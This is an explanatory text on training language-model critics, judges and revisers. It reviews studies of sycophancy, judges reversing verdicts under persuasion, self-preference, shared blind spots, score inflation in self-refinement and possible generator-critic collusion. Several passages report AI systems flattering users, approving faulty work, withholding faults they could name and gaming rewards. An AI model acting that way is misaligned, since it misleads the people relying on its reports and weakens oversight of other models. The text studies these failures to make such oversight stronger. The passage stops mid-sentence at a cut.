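Their remedy is a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the faults a critic names exist and justify its score. Experts graded a set of critiques for this purpose, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. If all the alleged faults are unreasonable, the critique gets 0. If only some are, it gets 0.5. If all of them hold up, it gets 1, unless the critique is badly expressed or its score doesn't fit the faults, in which case it gets 0.5. The critic's new reward is a product:

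R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Suppose an expert gives the odd-number proof a score of 0, and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Critique | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the repeated k, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents an error in line 3, scores it 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names both, scores it 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds no fault, scores it 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

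If the two rewards were averaged instead of multiplied, the critic that invented the error and the one that found nothing would each still get half the full reward.

The odd rule in the last row instructs the meta-verifier to accept a critique that finds no fault, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The meta-verifier therefore checks only for false charges, and only the score reward can penalize missed faults. This works well when the proof deserves 0, but less well when it deserves 0.5. A critic that calls such a proof perfect gets a score reward of 0.5 and a meta-verifier's grade of 1, so it earns 0.5. If it gives the right score and names one fault, it earns 1 if the fault is real and 0 if it isn't. When the critic correctly suspects a small flaw but is less than 50% sure where it is, approving the proof therefore has a higher expected reward than naming its best guess.

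After training with the product reward, the average quality of critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The critic predicted proof scores as accurately as before, so measuring only its verdicts would not have shown the improvement.

However, this rise is in the meta-verifier's own scores, and the critic had just been trained to raise those scores. Some of the increase may therefore reflect critiques that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts, as happened with judges and persuasive critics. The average also includes critiques that report no faults, which normally score 1, so the starting value of 0.85 doesn't mean that 15% of reported faults were invented. If half of the critiques reported no faults, the average score of the others would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

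The generator's training also uses the meta-verifier. The generator writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the reward for the assessment, which is again the product of score accuracy and the meta-verifier's grade. If a proof deserves 0, the generator gets no reward for calling it correct and up to 0.24 for identifying its faults. It can't get that 0.24 by inventing faults, at least when the meta-verifier recognizes that they are invented.

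### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and labelling its proofs took experts longer. Shao and colleagues replaced most of this work with repeated criticism:

1. The critic writes several independent critiques of each proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
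3. If enough valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no critique reports a fault that survives checking, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Repetition helps find faults that one critique would probably miss. If a single critique has a 20% chance of naming a subtle fault, sixteen independent ones have a 97% chance of naming it at least once. But repetition also gives invented faults more chances to be confirmed. Suppose that 20 critiques of a sound proof each invent a fault and give the same low score, and that a single assessment wrongly confirms such a fault 20% of the time. With five assessments per critique, a majority confirms a particular invented fault only about 6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 20 is confirmed is 70%. If three critiques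 must be judged valid before the label is lowered, the chance of wrongly lowering it falls to 11%.

As with several critics reviewing one answer, these figures hold only if the errors are independent. If every critique overlooks the same gap, the proof gets a label of 1 however many critiques there are.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced the experts' labels. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found good agreement with expert judgement, but they give no rate of agreement and don't separate false charges from missed faults. Experts also graded the finished system's best competition proofs, judging that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and awarding it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These results are good evidence that the whole system can write correct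 proofs, but weaker evidence about the critiques, because the search for those proofs started with 64 candidates per problem and 64 critiques of each, enough to tolerate many bad critiques.

### Is a charge easier to check than to find?

Shao and colleagues say that reviewing a named fault is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. Reviewing is clearly easier for the odd-number proof. Checking the charge against line 3 takes one addition, while finding the repeated k requires asking what each line assumes.

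Experiments with people give some support for this. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a forerunner of CriticGPT, people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT also removed many of its bad comments. But helping someone notice a real fault is different from helping them reject an imaginary one. A reviewer needs only one input that breaks a program to confirm that it fails, but may have to understand why no such input exists to dismiss a false claim of failure.

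Similarly, the code reviewer described by Trębacz and colleagues caught a large share of the bugs that people had already confirmed, with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Additional computation mostly improved its confidence estimates and reduced false alarms. The test contained only known bugs, though, so it couldn't show whether any new bugs the reviewer reported were real.

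In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) tried DeepSeek's approach with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. They didn't have access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used GPT-5.2 to grade the critiques. This had little effect on how often a generator solved hard mathematics problems after up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision.

Shao and colleagues claimed better reasons, not better revisions, and trained their meta-verifier on experts' grades of critiques, so the result doesn't refute them. But it suggests that penalizing invented faults may not be enough. A penalty for the false charge against line 3 discourages that charge but doesn't indicate that the problem is in line 2. On problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solves, the critic may identify the real fault so rarely that training has little to reinforce. Wu and Raghunathan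 had more success training the critic to imitate a copy of itself that was given a reference solution.

The meta-verifier can also be wrong, and so could any model added to check it. DeepSeek's system ultimately relies on the experts who graded the early critiques, but later critics may make mistakes that those experts never saw. The roles also merge as training proceeds. One model learns both to criticise proofs and to check critiques, the generator starts from that model's weights, and in the competition experiments the final generator both writes and criticises the proofs. If it misunderstands a theorem, it can misuse the theorem in a proof and then approve the step, or it can criticise a correct use and then confirm that criticism.

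The best outside evidence about the reasons behind the verdicts comes from the competition problems that the system did not fully solve. Shao and colleagues report that it typically identified the genuine faults in its attempted proofs, but there were only four such problems across the three competitions.

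## Why critics come to approve too much

A critic can become too lenient for several reasons, and sharing a misunderstanding with the generator is only one of them. Suppose a critic approves the three-line median program, which is wrong for lists of even length. Earlier training may have rewarded the critic for being agreeable. It may share the generator's mistaken assumption that a sorted list always has a single middle element. It may be giving the program credit for changes it requested in earlier rounds. Or it may rate the program as probably wrong but fail to identify the fault. All four causes lead to the same missed fault, but fixing one may not fix the others.

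### Agreement that earned a reward

Developers commonly train assistants to write answers that score highly with a preference model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people will choose. If people like being agreed with, this process rewards agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in finished assistants and in the preferences used to train them.

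"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants commented on each text, then did so again after being told that the user liked or disliked it, or had or hadn't written it. Their comments became more positive when they were told that the user liked the text or had written it, and more negative when they were told that the user disliked it, although the text was the same.

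To find out what the training data rewarded, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the model

P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they don't differ, and αᵢ is the estimated effect of that feature. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. The effects were modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and the same data also rewarded truthfulness.

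Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions, comparing answers that convincingly agreed with the misconception to answers that corrected it. The model scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. People also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts, so these figures apply to unusually persuasive answers. A critic trained on such preferences would still score badly if it called an answer wrong without explaining why.

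It is less clear which stage of training creates the habit. Claude 2's feedback became more biased during reinforcement learning, but some sycophancy preceded that stage. Using the same preference model to choose the best of several answers even made some forms of sycophancy rarer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models from different stages. Models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, but every post-trained version dropped answers for this reason. Post-training includes both imitating example answers and learning from preferences, so either could contribute.

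### Verdicts that change under pushback

A critic or judge that gives way easily will end up approving faulty work if the generator can reply to criticism. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta had nine models judge 14 tasks, such as whether a text was harmful or written by AI, and then challenged the verdicts for up to ten turns. Repeating the question or reordering the arguments changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts. Falsely claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict changed 19% to 71%, depending on the task. When another model argued against the verdicts and adapted its arguments to the conversation, 62% to 91% changed. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) also found that judges were stable under a neutral follow-up but reversed 49% of their decisions when challenged.

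In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure were away from the correct label, as were 70% of those with the adaptive persuader. A judge's change of mind was therefore poor evidence that its first verdict had been mistaken. The judges didn't necessarily prefer wrong answers, since a judge that was right 60% of the time and gave way at random would also make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction.

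Pressure made the judges' yes-or-no verdicts stricter more often than more lenient, but it shifted their ratings from 1 to 5 towards leniency, perhaps because a rating can change by one point at a time. The researchers had also selected borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts that scripted pressure changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the adaptive persuader was just as effective. None of the tasks involved checking code or mathematics.

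How an objection is presented also matters. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and paired each answer with a different one from another model. They presented the second answer either as a user's objection or side by side with the first, then asked for a final choice. About half of the first answers were correct, and the second answer was correct whenever the first was wrong.

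| Form of the objection | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers dropped | Accuracy rises if fewer first answers are right than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| User's reply, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 59% |
| User's bare assertion of another answer | 76% | 93% | 55% |

The last column follows from the other two. If a share p of the first answers is right, objections help as long as the wrong answers they fix outnumber the right ones they spoil:

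(1 − p) × share of wrong answers dropped > p × share of right answers dropped

Objections therefore improved accuracy in this experiment, but the same behaviour would lower the accuracy of a judge whose first verdicts were right 80% of the time. Blunt assertions persuaded the models more often than full arguments. Seven of the eight models accepted an argument more often when it came as a user's reply than when it was shown side by side with the alternative, and GPT-4o mini did the opposite.

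### Shared blind spots

Even without pressure to approve, a critic can be lenient if it finds the generator's work familiar. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over text by other models or people. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference from self-recognition, because a model can prefer its own text without identifying it as its own.

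Self-preference is difficult to measure because a model's own answer may be the better one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares a common measure with an adjusted one. On MATH500, the apparent self-preference of five judges ranged from 16% to 47% with the common measure and from −7% to 19% with the adjusted one. For two of the judges, the adjusted result was not statistically significant.

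Shared mistakes are a broader problem, because they can also affect a critic from another company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how alike two models' answers are with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is about 0.73. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to every option instead of only their final choices.

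In one study, nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. Models more similar to the judge received higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because better models also tend to resemble good judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

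Suppose a critic checks each answer by solving the problem itself and approves if the two answers match. On four-option questions, if the generator's and critic's errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, two wrong answers would match a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, the critic would approve most of the generator's wrong answers on questions the critic also got wrong.

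Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models, grouping them by accuracy and measuring similarity only between models from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In an extreme example from that paper, two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. So improving both the generator and the critic may reduce the total number of errors but increase the share that both models make. These results are correlational, because the studies did not vary the similarity of two models while keeping their abilities fixed.

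### Scores that rise with every revision

Repeated revision can inflate a critic's scores even when no model's weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model was both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author revised it, and they repeated this five times. The researchers started from 23 human-written essays and ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4.

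Three people with a background in the humanities rated each version, using the same written criteria as the judge. Nobody rated more than one version from the same sequence of revisions, so the raters couldn't reward an essay for having improved. The researchers also gave each version to a fresh copy of the judge that saw none of the earlier drafts or comments.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop scored the original essays about as people did but scored the revisions much higher than people did. Human ratings fell in the last round, while the judge's scores stayed high. People saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Their ratings for depth, detail and style levelled off after the first revision or later declined. The fresh judge's scores stayed close to the human ratings, so using a language model as a judge didn't by itself cause the inflation.

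Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the author could see. Each saw either one or three, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences of revisions per model. The judge's scores rose clearly above the human ratings when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each combination, the study could easily have missed a smaller gap.

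Score inflation seems to depend on something about the judge's history matching the author's, but the experiment doesn't identify what. The researchers suggest that the author and the judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fresh judge was the same model too and didn't inflate its scores. The judge may also give credit when the author follows its advice, but this doesn't explain why a clear gap appeared when both saw one earlier round and not when the judge saw one and the author saw three.

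The inflation was weaker with GPT-4, and people rated its later revisions higher. Both models are old, and judging an essay is subjective. Even so, using scores like GPT-3.5's as a training reward would favor revisions that people considered no better.

### Noticing a fault and naming it

A critic may also recognize a bad answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models at five levels of ability. Each model learned to answer questions, predict whether an answer had a flaw, describe the flaw and revise the answer. It learned all four skills together, so it had the same knowledge available for each. The main question-answering task was to summarize one aspect of a passage. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique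 was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing between a pair of answers from the same model. In one, they kept the answer that the model considered less likely to have a flaw. In the other, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how serious any valid criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious fault. The gap between them is

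quality when choosing by verdict − quality when choosing by critique

A positive gap suggests that the model uses information in its verdicts that it leaves out of its critiques. The gap was positive for summaries and for a logic task called 3-SAT, in which the model assigns true or false to variables to make a formula true. It was negative for addition and for RACE, a reading comprehension test. On summaries, larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, but the gap stayed about the same size.

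This doesn't show that the models were concealing faults. Saunders and colleagues note that when judging summaries, a model might recognize the style of a writer who often makes mistakes and predict a flaw without having found one. The comparison also favours critiques in one respect, because a person checks each one and a lucky guess counts in full. That could help explain the negative gaps.

These models learned by imitating people's critiques, so their training didn't reward them for leaving faults unreported, but reinforcement learning can. Agarwal and colleagues' critic almost stopped reporting faults under a reward table that penalised mistaken reports, and DeepSeek's rewards can favour approval when a critic is uncertain where a small flaw lies. A critic trained with such rewards might not report a fault that it could have identified.

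### What makes critics less lenient

The obvious remedy for shared blind spots is to use a different model as the critic. Pan and colleagues didn't test this, but Goel and colleagues found indirect support for it when they trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when the two had been less similar before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

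Choosing a critic from another company doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its own verdicts more often than those of models from other companies (70% compared with 47%), but Grok 4.1 Reasoning did the opposite (19% compared with 36%). Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families under a shared prompt didn't make their errors independent. It would be safer to measure how often a proposed critic shares the generator's mistakes on problems with known answers.

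Hiding who wrote an answer counters a different bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections on a task with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Among selections of matched quality, labelling one as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. The judges' explanations may not reveal such effects. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers labelled as written by an expert or another person over those labelled as written by a language model, but never mentioned the labels in their written justifications.

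Removing an author label doesn't change the text's style, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found can influence self-preference. Removing the label also doesn't help if the critic would accept a false theorem regardless of who wrote the proof. These tests also examined judges scoring finished work, not critics during training.

There is more direct evidence for giving the critic a fresh context. Pan and colleagues' fresh judge stayed close to human ratings, and Kim and Khashabi found that models corrected mistakes most reliably when they compared the two answers side by side. They recommend starting a new session and presenting a disagreement as something to evaluate. In a training cycle, though, a critic without any history can't check whether the generator has fixed an earlier fault. Showing it the earlier criticisms without the scores or conversation might be a compromise, but neither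 experiment tested that.

There is less evidence for rewarding models that admit faults. Saunders and colleagues hope that training models to point out every flaw they notice would make them more trustworthy, but don't test this. DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards its generator for assessing its own proofs accurately, but the overall results don't show how much this contributed.

Sharma and colleagues instead changed the preference model's input, adding a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation. This made the chosen answers less sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen with the original model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth, and the added request closed only part of that gap.

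### Could the generator and critic collude?

A generator and critic trained together might learn to raise each other's rewards without doing the task, even with no plan or explicit agreement. If the generator happened to use a phrase that made the critic more likely to approve, and both models were rewarded for approval, training would reinforce both the phrase and the approval.

Whether a critic learns to approve too much depends on the rewards. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to help the other. In Motwani and colleagues' system, the models earn nothing for agreeing on a wrong answer. The risk is greater when both roles benefit from approval and nobody checks the answer independently. Sharing weights between the roles may add to the risk, because an update that makes the model more confident as a generator could also make it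 more lenient as a critic.

The closest observed case to collusion is the score inflation that Pan and colleagues found between two copies of GPT-3.5. The copies had no joint reward and were not trained together, so the result shows that two roles can drift in the same direction, but not that they learn to cooperate. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the critic's own rewards and the training method are enough to explain why it almost stopped reporting faults. Goel and colleagues mention scheming between similar models only as a possibility. These experiments provide evidence of shared errors and weak oversight, but collusion between jointly trained roles remains a theoretical concern.

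One way to look for it would be to give a trained critic faulty answers from its own partner and similarly faulty answers from a generator trained in a separate run. If the critic missed more of its partner's faults, another model could reword the partner's answers without changing their content. If the critic then caught the faults, it would have been responding to something in the original wording. If it still missed them, shared blind spots would be the more likely explanation.

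## How the synthesizer responds to true and false criticism

A charge affects the final answer only through the synthesizer, which may use it to repair a fault, ignore it, or spoil an answer that was right. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, g the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and d the damage rate (the share of right answers that revision makes wrong). Accuracy after revision is then

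a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × g

As with objections from users, revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a) × g is greater than a × d. With a repair rate of 30%, the damage rate has to stay below these limits:

| First answers that are right | Damage rate must stay below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 1.6% |

The limit tightens as the generator improves because the synthesizer has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers that it could make wrong. False criticism therefore does more harm, even if the critic and the synthesizer behave as before.

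The repair rate and the damage rate both depend on the critic and the synthesizer together. The earlier critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the synthesizer changes only flagged answers, repairing 40% of the wrong ones and spoiling half of the right ones, the repair rate is 32% and the damage rate is 5%. Revision then raises a weaker generator's accuracy from 60% to about 70%, but lowers a stronger generator's accuracy from 95% to about 92%. With the same critic and repair rate, the synthesizer would help the stronger generator only if it spoiled fewer than about one in six of the right answers that the critic flags.

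### Giving way to a bare challenge

A critic can challenge an answer without naming a fault. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such challenges in its FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered classification questions from seven tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies. A simulated user then challenged each answer, right or wrong, with one of five fixed sentences. If the reply was unclear, the user asked for a final answer.

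Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. Wording made a large difference, with the models changing 24% of answers when asked whether they were absolutely certain and 57% when told "I don't think so, are you sure?"

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, yet they all lost accuracy. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, but about 88% of its first answers were right. Changing right answers therefore lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, while changing wrong answers could raise it by at most 3.5. Fine-tuning a small model, Mistral-7B, on made-up conversations of this kind reduced its loss of accuracy by 60%.

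Those models are now old. Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and counted only the difference, because a model may change its answer when simply asked again. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

On 240 short moral stories, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3 and 15. Opus 5's rate hardly changed in either case. Across the models, sensitivity to one kind of objection barely predicted sensitivity to the other. A synthesizer that resists mild disagreement may therefore still give way to a critic that proposes a different answer.

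Huang and Zhang don't treat the stories' consensus verdicts as the truth, so they also gave six models arithmetic problems to tell good changes of answer from bad ones. When challenged, Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Of the replies with working, 85% to 94% ended on the correct side. A mild challenge made it drop wrong answers 65 points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without recalculating, and a user's opposing opinion made it drop right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Both models change their answers often, but only Sonnet 4.6 would make a good synthesizer for these problems.

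The synthesizer's reaction also depends on how much of the generator's working it sees. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's own answer with prepared text. Objections made the model drop a right answer 17 to 32 points more often when the text gave only the result, but only 4 to 6 points more often when it gave a full, correct derivation. However, a derivation with one planted error also made the model less likely to drop a wrong answer, so showing the working may help preserve wrong answers as well as right ones. The protective effect of a correct derivation was not clear on a fresh set of problems.

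### What a critique has to contain

Some models are bad at both resisting false criticism and accepting true criticism. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pushback, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the first answers are right.

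One reason for the low repair rate is that an objection without content gives the model no information for correcting its answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of objecting from the effect of supplying an answer, using small open models and short factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers when the question was repeated once. Asking several more times repaired two of them, and starting a new conversation repaired none. Telling the model the correct answer repaired 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

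Evidence worked in much the same way. Models corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors when given a retrieved sentence that contained the answer, but at most 12% under Tran's main scoring method when the sentence lacked it. In the worst case, a sentence without the answer also made a model abandon 70% of its correct answers. An irrelevant document in a critique can therefore do as much harm as a false criticism.

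Factual recall is probably the hardest case for a critic that doesn't know the answer, since a model can't work out a forgotten name by thinking harder. In the median program, however, the critic only needs to mention the list [1, 2, 3, 4], and the synthesizer can trace the program on it and find the bug itself.

Detailed false criticism can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed a model a coherent argument for a wrong option after it had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. They had models write these arguments and left out any sign that a user disagreed. With reasoning modes switched off, seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%.

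If a critic made equally persuasive arguments against one in ten of GPT-5.1's right answers, the damage rate would be about 2.3%. That is already above the 1.6% limit that applies when the generator is right 95% of the time and the synthesizer repairs 30% of errors.

The model that received the argument explained 77% of the variation in results, compared with 12% for the model that wrote it. This suggests that choosing a better synthesizer protects right answers more than changing the source of the false criticism. Nikeghbal and colleagues also found that telling a model it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by an average of 7 points. In systems where one model fills every role, it may be safer not to tell the synthesizer who wrote the critique.

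Training the synthesizer to resist all criticism would lower the repair rate along with the damage rate. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore measures two behaviours separately: abandoning a right answer after pushback that adds no information, and correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. As the title indicates, training a model not to abandon right answers can impair its ability to correct wrong ones.

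### Rewarding the change in the answer

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, build this distinction into the reward. Their model answers a science question, receives feedback and answers again. The feedback opposes the first answer, supports it or neutrally asks for a check, and it never contains information about the question. Because the training varies the tone at random, the model can't succeed by always changing its answer or always keeping it. The reward depends on both answers:

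| First answer | Second answer | Name | Reward | Reward for the final answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | 1.0 | 1 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | 0.6 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 | 0 |

"Sycophancy" here means that the model revising an answer gives way, which is a different failure from a critic approving too much.

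A reward for the final answer alone is symmetric, because correcting a wrong answer gains as much as spoiling a right one loses. Suppose a model is unsure of its first answer but has an alternative that will be right whenever the first is wrong. Under the symmetric reward, switching raises the expected reward if the first answer is less than 50% likely to be right. Under Xu and colleagues' weights, correcting a wrong answer earns 1.1 more than leaving it, and spoiling a right answer earns 1.6 less than keeping it. Switching then raises the expected reward only if the first answer is less than about 41% likely to be right, so the model needs stronger grounds to switch.

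The symmetric reward also gives the same score to an answer that was right throughout and one that the model repaired. If every attempt at a question ends correctly, all the attempts score the same and training has nothing to reinforce. Xu and colleagues found that their reward varied more than the symmetric one between attempts at the same question.

The parts of the method were added one at a time to Qwen3.5-9B. The figures are averages over three sets of questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. The changes are given as shares of all questions, not as repair and damage rates.

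| Added to the method | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Separate rewards for the four changes | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted weights | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| More training weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| A separate model that picks the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

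With the reward for the final answer, repairs and damage both rose and almost cancelled out. The full method raised the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 38.2% to 51.5%, while the best competing method reached 41.7%.

The weights reward starting wrong and ending right more than being right throughout, so a model could gain by making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by directing most of the training at the second answer. First answers became slightly less accurate in the smaller model (from 39.2% to 37.9%) and slightly more accurate in the larger one (from 45.3% to 46.6%), so there is no clear sign of deliberate mistakes.

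Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs, but at 0.4 repairs fell sharply and the model changed more right answers to wrong ones. The method is also limited for three-role systems, because feedback that conveys only a tone of voice can't teach a synthesizer to distinguish real criticism from invented criticism.

### Training all three roles

Training the critic as well raises the problem of which model deserves credit for the final answer. Motwani and colleagues pass credit backwards through a tree. For each training question, the generator writes three answers, the critic writes three critiques of each answer, and the synthesizer writes three revisions for each critique, 27 in all. As before, a critique's score is the share of its revisions that are right. A first answer's score is the average of its critiques' scores. Answers and critiques that score above one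 half count as good examples.

The faulty median program might receive three critiques. The first names only the real fault, and all three revisions pass. The second also names the imaginary fault, and two revisions pass. The third approves the program, and no revisions pass. The critiques are worth 1, 2/3 and 0, so the program is worth their average, 5/9, and counts as a good example for the generator despite its bug. Motwani and colleagues accept this because an unfinished or faulty answer can be useful if the later roles complete it. But training on such examples could make the generator worse when it is used alone.

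They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on MATH, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA).

| System | MATH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator alone | 49.5% | 84.3% | 74.5% |
| Three untrained roles | 51.8% | 84.8% | 77.5% |
| Three trained roles | 52.3% | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| Three untrained roles, vote over three runs | 53.5% | 87.0% | 79.0% |
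| Three trained roles, vote over three runs | 57.3% | 90.5% | 81.5% |

Training all three roles made almost no difference in a single run and helped only with a majority vote. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to occasional hallucinations, which voting removes. Replacing any one trained role with its untrained version lowered the voted scores by 2 to 6 points, so training each role seems to help. The results varied too much between test samples to show which role matters most.

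*MarsRL* instead gives each role its own reward. The generator and the synthesizer earn a reward when their answers match a reference answer, and the critic earns one when its verdict on the answer is right. Training covers up to two rounds of criticism and revision. The researchers tested the system on AIME 2025 and the harder BeyondAIME, averaging results over 32 attempts.

| Model | AIME 2025, first answer | After revision | BeyondAIME, first answer | After revision |
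|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 86.5% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 91.1% | 93.3% | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 92.3% | 91.2% | 70.6% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, untrained | 86.2% | 88.3% | 71.3% | 72.0% |

Revision lowered the accuracy of both untrained Qwen models, as the revision arithmetic predicts when revision corrects too few wrong answers to make up for the right ones it spoils. After training, revision raised accuracy by 2.2 points on AIME 2025 and 3.6 on BeyondAIME, but more than half of the overall improvement came from better first answers.

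The researchers also chose what each role trained on. The critic mostly saw wrong answers, and the synthesizer mostly saw critiques that had correctly rejected an answer. This worked better on AIME 2025 than random or balanced selection, but it may give the synthesizer little practice at resisting false criticism, which would matter more with a less reliable critic.

### How one role can hide another

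When the critic's reward depends on the revision, the critic learns from the difference

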